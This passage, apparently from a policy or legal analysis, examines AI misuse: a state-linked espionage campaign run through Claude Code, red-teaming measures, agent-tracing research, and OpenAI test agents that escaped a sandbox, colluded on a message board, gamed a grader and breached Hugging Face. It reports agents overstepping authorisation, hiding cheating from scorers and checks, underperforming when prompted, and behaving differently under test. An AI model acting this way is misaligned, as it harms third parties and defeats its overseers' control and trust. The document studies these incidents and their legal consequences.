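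According to Mint, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied to the eight states that no system is perfect, that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them with experts, and that it wanted to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. The Raines have requested quarterly audits by an independent monitor, which would let outsiders check whether those protections still work after months of conversation.

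## A hacking campaign run through Claude, and what red-teaming can show

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, caught people using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic believes they worked for the Chinese state. The word "misuse" fits what they did much better than it fits a suicidal teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, which is how OpenAI uses it. Most of what is publicly known about Claude's role comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

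### What the hackers did and what the model did

The group went after about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A person chose each target. Software the group had built then divided the job into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code. These copies mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of this tactical work, at a pace no human team could match.

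People still made the main decisions, approving the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, one to four hours of work by the model required 2 to 10 minutes of a person's time. But the 80% to 90% figure excludes the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

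Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with hacking campaigns like this one. The hackers got past that training by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own, so the adversarial intent was entirely theirs. Most crimes require a person to know what they are taking part in, and a human contractor deceived in the same way probably would not.

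The model also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results.

### Evidence about who was behind it

Anthropic could see from its logs what the accounts had asked Claude to do, but it had to infer who was using them. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and a list of targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not disclose all the evidence.

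Office hours are weak evidence, because many people in the same time zone keep them and a careful intruder can imitate them. The overlaps with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has been in their networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

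Anthropic could have published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts its report with one that the security firm Volexity had released a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators and explained that no single piece of data could prove the group used a language model. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps those defenders, but the public must still rely on Anthropic's word for its accusation against a foreign government.

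Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suggested they wanted to be seen. They may also have found Claude better at the job than the alternatives.

During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that detect cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect it earlier. In a later analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

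### The same methods in other hands

By the following summer, this way of working had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. The group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion collective, gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some of which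 included people's political opinions.

These cases make it harder to identify an attacker. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a well-funded state, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates also used stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model, so the vendor's records identify the customer rather than the attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different companies' models at different stages, so even an accurate log may cover only part of an operation.

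### Tracing an agent to its owner

The victim of an attack by an AI agent can see the agent's actions without knowing who runs it, while the company that hosts the model can see the account but not what the agent does outside the company's systems. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that the law has long dealt with a similar problem among humans. When a person acts for someone else, agency law encourages disclosing who that is, so that others can decide whether to do business and the right party is held liable. The paper argues that computer scientists have largely neglected this.

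Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to link an agent that a victim encounters to the vendor account behind it. Suppose an unknown agent keeps writing to the hospital's help desk to extract patient data. The police, or another authority that the vendor trusts, put a unique reference code in the hospital's next reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the vendor's logs. The authority then gives the vendor the code and the approximate time, and the vendor searches for the session and the account.

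An exact code works well if the owner is not trying to hide, as with a badly configured agent, but a malicious owner can destroy the code by having software reword everything before the model reads it. For such owners, the researchers mark the content with a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and manner of speaking. The authority secretly picks *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the vendor looks for sessions that show at least *m* of those *k*. In the conversation experiments *n* was 30, so with *k* = 5 there were 142,506 possible combinations. Even an owner who knows the list does not know which properties to remove, and removing them all would also remove information the agent needs.

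The experiments covered simulated conversations, web pages, and an agent attempting hacking exercises. With five properties, the results were:

| | Marked sessions found | After the owner rewords everything | After the owner rewrites every listed property | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
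| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In conversations, an owner who knew the list could usually evade detection by rewriting the messages. Using nine properties raised detection under the same rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, and a scam agent is of little use to its owner without its victims' names and account numbers.

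Even a low false-match rate can flag many innocent sessions. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a rate of 1.5% flags about 150 innocent sessions alongside the one being sought. Requiring six matches out of nine properties lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent sessions, but finds only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a ranked list for the vendor to investigate. It would not be enough to identify a defendant in court.

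The method also requires a cooperative vendor that keeps logs, and an agent that reads the marked content. It cannot trace an owner who runs a downloaded model on private hardware. The account holder may also not be the culprit. If someone used a stolen key, the search leads to the customer it was stolen from. If the hospital's agent obeyed the hacker's hidden order, the search would correctly identify the hospital as the agent's owner but reveal nothing about the hacker.

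### What red-teaming measures

Developers use red-teaming to look for weaknesses before real attackers find them. Both their own staff and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do this testing. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs public competitions and has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. It also tests models privately for the labs, but it pays for its public evaluations itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

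The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They hid instructions in material an agent would read, as the hacker does in the hospital story. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

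These rates don't estimate how often agents are hijacked in practice. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages real attackers often lack. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some targets received more skilled attention than others. The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that tests have to keep changing as attackers do.

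Results also depend on how persistent the attacker is allowed to be. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which the user was the attacker, as in the espionage campaign. Against Claude models, a low single-digit percentage of one-off requests succeeded, compared with 11% to 16% of attacks over several turns. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Some Amazon models did better against the longer attacks, so a buyer who compared only one-off scores would have ranked the models wrongly.

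Two newer sets of tests each use another measure of success. Gray Swan's public tracker measures how often hidden instructions compromise an agent within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable attacks that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives results from 1,500 attacks on each of four models.

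| Test | What it counts | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Cisco, in Help Net Security | Successful attacks over several turns | About 8% | 88% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica | Cases compromised within 15 attacks | 2.3% | 94.3% |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 448 |

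FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a basic set of attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques, so one may still exist. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Safeguards can still make an attack much harder. One search for a biological misuse jailbreak took the experts 40 times as long as the same search on a model released six months earlier.

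Testing for refusals would probably not have stopped the espionage campaign. Legitimate security firms send many of the same requests, so a model may be right to accept each one on its own. The warning sign was the pattern across many sessions, and Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity. A better test would have red-teamers run a whole simulated campaign and measure how long the developer takes to notice it.

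### Random failures, persistent attackers and models that recognise a test

The limit of 1 in 1,000 that the hospital could draw from its 3,000 clean trials comes from a simple rule. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

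A failure rate of up to 0.1% may be good enough for one hospital, but it still allows a million failures in a billion uses. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need three billion trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

An attacker can rely on similar arithmetic. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is

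1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

At the competition's rates, an attacker would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 34 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Opus 4.5's error rate of 0.5% would be tolerable in much office software, where nobody is trying to trigger the error, but a model with that rate offers little protection against someone who can automate 600 attempts.

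Real attempts are not independent, however. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and never succeeded in 24 of its 37 scenarios, so another 600 attempts at one of those 24 might well all fail. But when the researchers reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a second success can take far fewer attempts than the first.

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on which attacks they choose, and skilled attackers do not choose at random. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition that had over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or roughly 3.4%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. When the researchers used a chosen subset of the attacks, ten queries were enough to produce nearly every forbidden behaviour in most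 models.

Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 2% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34.

Monitoring has cut the attacker's chances from near certainty to about one in three, although the model is no harder to fool. An attacker with three accounts has a 71% chance, which is one reason stolen keys are so valuable. A red-team exercise that gives participants unlimited attempts does not measure the protection monitoring provides.

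FAR.AI's clean results need similarly careful reading. If none of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks works, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate of further attacks assembled in the same way. That bound doesn't cover techniques missing from FAR.AI's collection.

Both calculations fail for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the hospital's 3,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Only the other 30 trials could then reveal a failure, and the chance that the model passes all 30 is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The hospital would probably conclude that the failure rate was below 0.1% when in real use it was ten times that. Making the trials harder to distinguish from real work would help much more than running more trials of the same kind.

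There is some evidence that models can adjust their performance in this way. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, reports the UK institute's finding that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to. Propensity evaluations are needed to test whether a model would do so unprompted, but models may recognise those as tests too.

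### When a developer answers for a criminal user

The organisations the hackers robbed are unlikely to recover anything from them. American courts generally cannot hear suits against foreign states. An exception for injuries covers only wrongs committed entirely within the United States, and in 2017 an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware lost his case for that reason. A victim seeking compensation would therefore turn to the developer.

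Negligence is the most likely claim, but another person's crime makes it harder to prove. The law does not usually require a company to protect people from criminals unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or its own conduct has increased the danger. A deliberate crime can also break the chain of causation. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway spilled petrol in a street and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railway had no duty to anticipate a crime.

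Courts have since relaxed this rule. A crime generally does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. In 1970, a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable for an assault in a shared hallway because he knew of earlier attacks and let security decline. But in 1998 another appeals court rejected a claim against fertiliser makers over the Oklahoma City bombing. It treated the bombing as a supervening cause, which cuts off the responsibility of those who acted earlier.

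Like the landlord, a developer keeps control. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers and can close an account, whereas a fertiliser maker cannot watch what happens to a bag after the sale. Anthropic also had warning, because it had reported earlier in 2025 that criminals were using Claude in intrusions. Now that it has disclosed the campaign, as it did in November, no major developer can easily argue that a similar one was unforeseeable.

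FAR.AI's comparison could help a victim prove that a developer was careless. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none on the other two models. FAR.AI says existing engineering could have prevented the weaknesses. A competitor's working safeguard is the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. The comparison would also help a developer whose model had resisted the attacks.

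Developers have a strong reply on causation, because a state that can fund ten skilled hackers might have carried out the campaign without Claude, using the same openly available tools. A court would therefore also have to answer Easterly's question about which tasks AI sped up. The victim would have a better case if the attacker were a lone activist who could not otherwise have managed the attack. Awkwardly, this means a developer would be easiest to hold responsible when it helped the least capable criminals.

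Liability could also make useful tools worse. Anthropic argues that the abilities the hackers exploited are crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. A developer that had to pay damages every time someone tricked its model might make the model refuse all security work. Criminals could still turn to models without safety training, although Riedl and Desai note that running these often requires suitable hardware and technical skill. And if courts treat a company's threat reports as proof that it foresaw the next attack, its lawyers will want it to publish fewer of them, much as Workday's lawyers kept its bias tests confidential.

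These objections are weaker against a narrower rule. A developer could be liable if it ignored warnings from its own monitoring or left out an affordable safeguard that its competitors had shown to work, but not merely because a skilled attacker had fooled its model. This rule would give developers a reason to look for abuse, provided courts also counted prompt detection and disclosure in their favour. But a company whose trade secrets were stolen could prove that the developer was careless and still recover nothing, because the loss is usually purely economic.

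## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it was over. In the espionage campaign run through Claude, by contrast, people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

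### A hacking test with a way out

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests to learn how capable a model is before deciding what safeguards it needs. A model that refuses to hack would score badly whatever its abilities, so OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its public products. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's customers get.

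Isolation was supposed to make up for this. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact agents working on other tasks. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could fetch files from the internet. Flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about gave the agents a way out of the sandbox.

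Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

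### From a request for help to an attack

Agents had got around the isolation before. In May, during a training run, one of them needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer. By late May some had also reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time. On June 27 a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. The company also closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing.

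On July 8 an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were on the board, by METR's count. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, agreed on who could stop the work, and passed on their notes when their computing budgets ran out. Because the results might help the others, some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing.

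On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next three days about 700 agents joined an attack that used these credentials along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data. During the attack they took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as their base for much of the operation.

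Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the alert came from a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company shut the agents out on July 13, reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16, still without knowing whose agents they were. It did have plenty of evidence of what they had done. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline based on about 17,600 recovered actions. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained attack code, so it had to use a downloadable model on its own servers.

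OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert revealed a problem in OpenAI's research systems, which agents had also broken into by then. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

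The podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) gives a different version, in which OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face came to it with the accusation. The accounts agree on the more important point, which is that Hugging Face could describe the attack but not identify the attacker, while OpenAI had the attacker's complete reasoning on file but had not looked at it.

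### A test score as the motive

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. It results from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader rewards only what its designers thought to check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, without finishing the race.

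After the attack, OpenAI searched its training records and found more serious examples. One agent had to recreate software that it could query but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score, so the training reinforced the break-in. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. By Shah and colleagues' test, such a learned habit is an intrinsic reason, which makes the attack a case of misalignment.

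The agents that ended up on the message board were mostly stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the authors of ExploitGym think that many tasks are impossible. The 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, that makes

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An impossible task may not have been necessary, however. Salib, a law professor, points out that students also cheat on exams they merely find too hard. OpenAI found too that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

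Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they did not submit it because they feared failing a second check. The published description of ExploitGym mentions such a check, on whether the solver used the intended flaw. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. Early accounts had supposed that they wanted to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack gained them nothing.

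METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several. The most common were these, with the wish to help other agents added for comparison:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
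| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but none of the reasons they recorded was a wish to damage Hugging Face.

Adversarial intent also covers doing something one knows to be forbidden, and the evidence against the agents is stronger in this sense. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but carried on, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts for such remarks and often found them. Many agents also looked for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer and get past automatic security checks, though they seldom wrote about deceiving people.

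A few agents refused to take part. Others set limits, such as not deleting anything, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked application. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

These remarks are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agents wrote them before acting, not in response to a request for an explanation. They may still not show everything that influenced the model. By analogy with the lawyers' scale, they suggest knowledge without a purpose to harm.

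### The warnings OpenAI missed

ExploitGym measures what a model can do. OpenAI built a propensity evaluation only after the attack, to measure how often a model taking the test chooses to break into systems outside it. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. This is more reassuring for ordinary customers than for containment. A hundredfold cut would still have left seven attackers out of 700 acting independently, and because these agents worked together, only one had to find the credentials and share them.

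OpenAI also had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and studied this behaviour. Even so, the agents wrote about their cheating so openly that an older monitor would have had a good chance of catching it.

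In a lawsuit, what OpenAI's staff had already seen would matter more than what a monitor might have caught. By June 27, employees had found both the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the security incident in July had not been told how significant these were. That may not help OpenAI much, because courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. Salib draws the more worrying conclusion that an agent breaking out of its sandbox would fail to alarm people only if they saw agents trying such things all the time.

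### An outside review on agreed terms

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described industry pressure on the company to explain how the attack happened. OpenAI promised a technical report and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

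They had good access to the evidence. They read the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they questioned nine researchers. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, then supplied a much larger set when they pointed out the gaps. They then traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI therefore probably did not withhold many important transcripts from those days.

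The agreed scope was a bigger limitation. The investigators answered seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about events between June 26 and July 13. This excluded the first messages in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the safeguards were adequate. A court deciding whether OpenAI was at fault would want to know about these matters, but the public has only OpenAI's word on them. OpenAI does admit in its report that it missed signals, which makes the report more credible than if it had admitted no mistakes.

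OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. It withheld some details of how it had trained the research model and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from cases it marks in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions in drafting the report.

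Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the three relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying but could not rule it out. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI would have had to let confidential data leave its systems.

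Frazier, a law lecturer who hosts the podcast, complains that outside evaluation is too small for its task and depends on the companies' goodwill. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien argue that government agencies should be able to receive and verify incident reports. An independent accident investigator would go further. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash, can demand evidence, set its own questions and publish without a company's permission. Congress has also barred the use of the board's accident reports in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its findings. A similar body for AI would remove the worry that METR describes, because it would not need companies to invite it back.

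### Intentional access and reckless damage

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that OpenAI could be liable under it because it disabled safeguards on a highly capable model and left a connection to the outside world. They rely on the middle one of three offences that concern damage:

| Offence | What the defendant did | State of mind about the damage |
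|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intended it |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about it |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required, but there must also be a loss |

In the second offence, recklessness applies only to the damage, and a prosecutor must also prove that the defendant meant to get into a computer without permission. A thief who breaks into a hospital's billing system and recklessly crashes it fits this description. If the hospital's IT manager gives an agent far too much freedom and it breaks into a neighbouring clinic's computers, the manager may have been reckless but never intended to access those computers. OpenAI's position is much closer to the manager's, because its staff wanted the agents to attack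 practice targets that OpenAI had set up.

The Act's separate offence of obtaining information fits the agents' copying of private data better than the damage offences do, because the Act defines damage as impairing data or systems. But that offence also requires intentional access, so using it instead does not avoid the problem.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who had released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that it affected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet in 1988. Morris had wanted to measure the network and had not meant to disable anything. The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended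 the unauthorised access. It did not matter that the program spread without further direction from him. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, however inadequately, to contain its agents.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the plaintiff claimed that the carmaker had damaged a vehicle's system with a remote software update. Porsche had sent the update on purpose, but nobody had wanted the damage. A federal court in Georgia still found that the complaint adequately alleged intent. Both cases help to show that a defendant need not want the harm, but in neither did the software enter a computer whose owner meant to keep it out.

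A prosecutor might try to establish intent by attributing the agents' decisions to OpenAI, as courts attribute an employee's acts to an employer, since the agents knew, in some sense, that they had no permission. But no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would avoid this question because they do not depend on intent.

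A simpler argument would be that staff knew what the agents were doing. If they had watched agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue, a jury could infer that they intended the intrusion. Agents did use exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI does not report that anyone saw this, and it discovered the July attack only afterwards. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who harshly criticized OpenAI's announcement but agreed that the law requires a person to "knowingly hack a website".

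Victims can also sue under the Act, and their losses include the cost of investigating and repairing their systems. Hugging Face could easily show such costs, but a civil claim also requires a violation, so the claim would face the same gap. The Indian Express reports another ruling, from August 5, in which an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. The ruling is a weak defence for OpenAI because Perplexity's agents were acting for human users, while OpenAI's agents had nobody's permission to enter Hugging Face.

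In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may influence which cases prosecutors choose, but they would still have to prove every element of the offence.

British prosecutors would have a similar difficulty. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the defendant to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) doubts that this intent was present and identifies a possible gap in the law for companies that recklessly release a dangerous system. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, so OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that it never had Hugging Face in mind. Prosecutors would still have to show that someone intended unauthorised access to some computer.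 Another section covers reckless impairment of a computer, but it also requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised.

Parliament or Congress could make it an offence to recklessly let such a system escape. This would cover the conduct that most needs deterring, but it might also discourage companies from running dangerous tests that reveal what their models can do. A narrower offence could apply only to a developer that ignored signs of an escape, and would not cover careful testing.

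In a negligence suit, OpenAI would probably argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, but the sightings in May and June would make that hard to believe. The Indian Express adds that a new California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI system, though they can still dispute causation or blame others. The remaining obstacle for Hugging Face would be that its loss, like that of the espionage campaign's victims, is purely economic.

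### A normal accident, human hubris or rogue AI

The Foundation for American Innovation takes the idea of a "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the accident at Three Mile Island, that some failures are practically inevitable in complex systems, however well people manage them. Much of the OpenAI incident fits this description, since a package store, a few impossible tasks and some training in teamwork were each fairly harmless until they were combined. The foundation wants society to learn from such accidents instead of banning the experiments, and notes that the Morris worm led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team.

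Perrow's idea fits the first escape in May better than the attack in July, which was hardly inevitable after so much warning. By July OpenAI had seen the messages, the internet access and an outage that agents had caused, and it had a monitor that it was not using on these tests.

Other commentators, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, called the attack "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to disable the safeguards. Uber engineers had similarly switched off the emergency brake before the Tempe crash, but OpenAI had a better reason, since it could not measure hacking ability with a model that refused to hack. METR understands that neither model was a version built simply to obey every request, so some of the training that normally discourages such behaviour was probably in place and failed.

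Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes this as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out successfully, and says few people seemed ready to face the implications. Covino and colleagues also distinguish it from the espionage campaign. The evidence supports the view that the agents chose the target and methods themselves, but gives little support to the idea that they sought power for its own sake. For instance, one of the leading agents on the board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search turned up nothing that would help with the test.

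Cohen and colleagues think that both the hubris and the rogue AI readings support liability under the hacking statute. The hubris reading helps to prove recklessness, but the rogue AI reading weakens the prosecution's case, because the more the agents decided for themselves, the less likely it is that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. A negligence claim could use both readings, since a careful company takes more precautions with agents it has already seen break rules.

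### What Hugging Face wanted, and what OpenAI had to report

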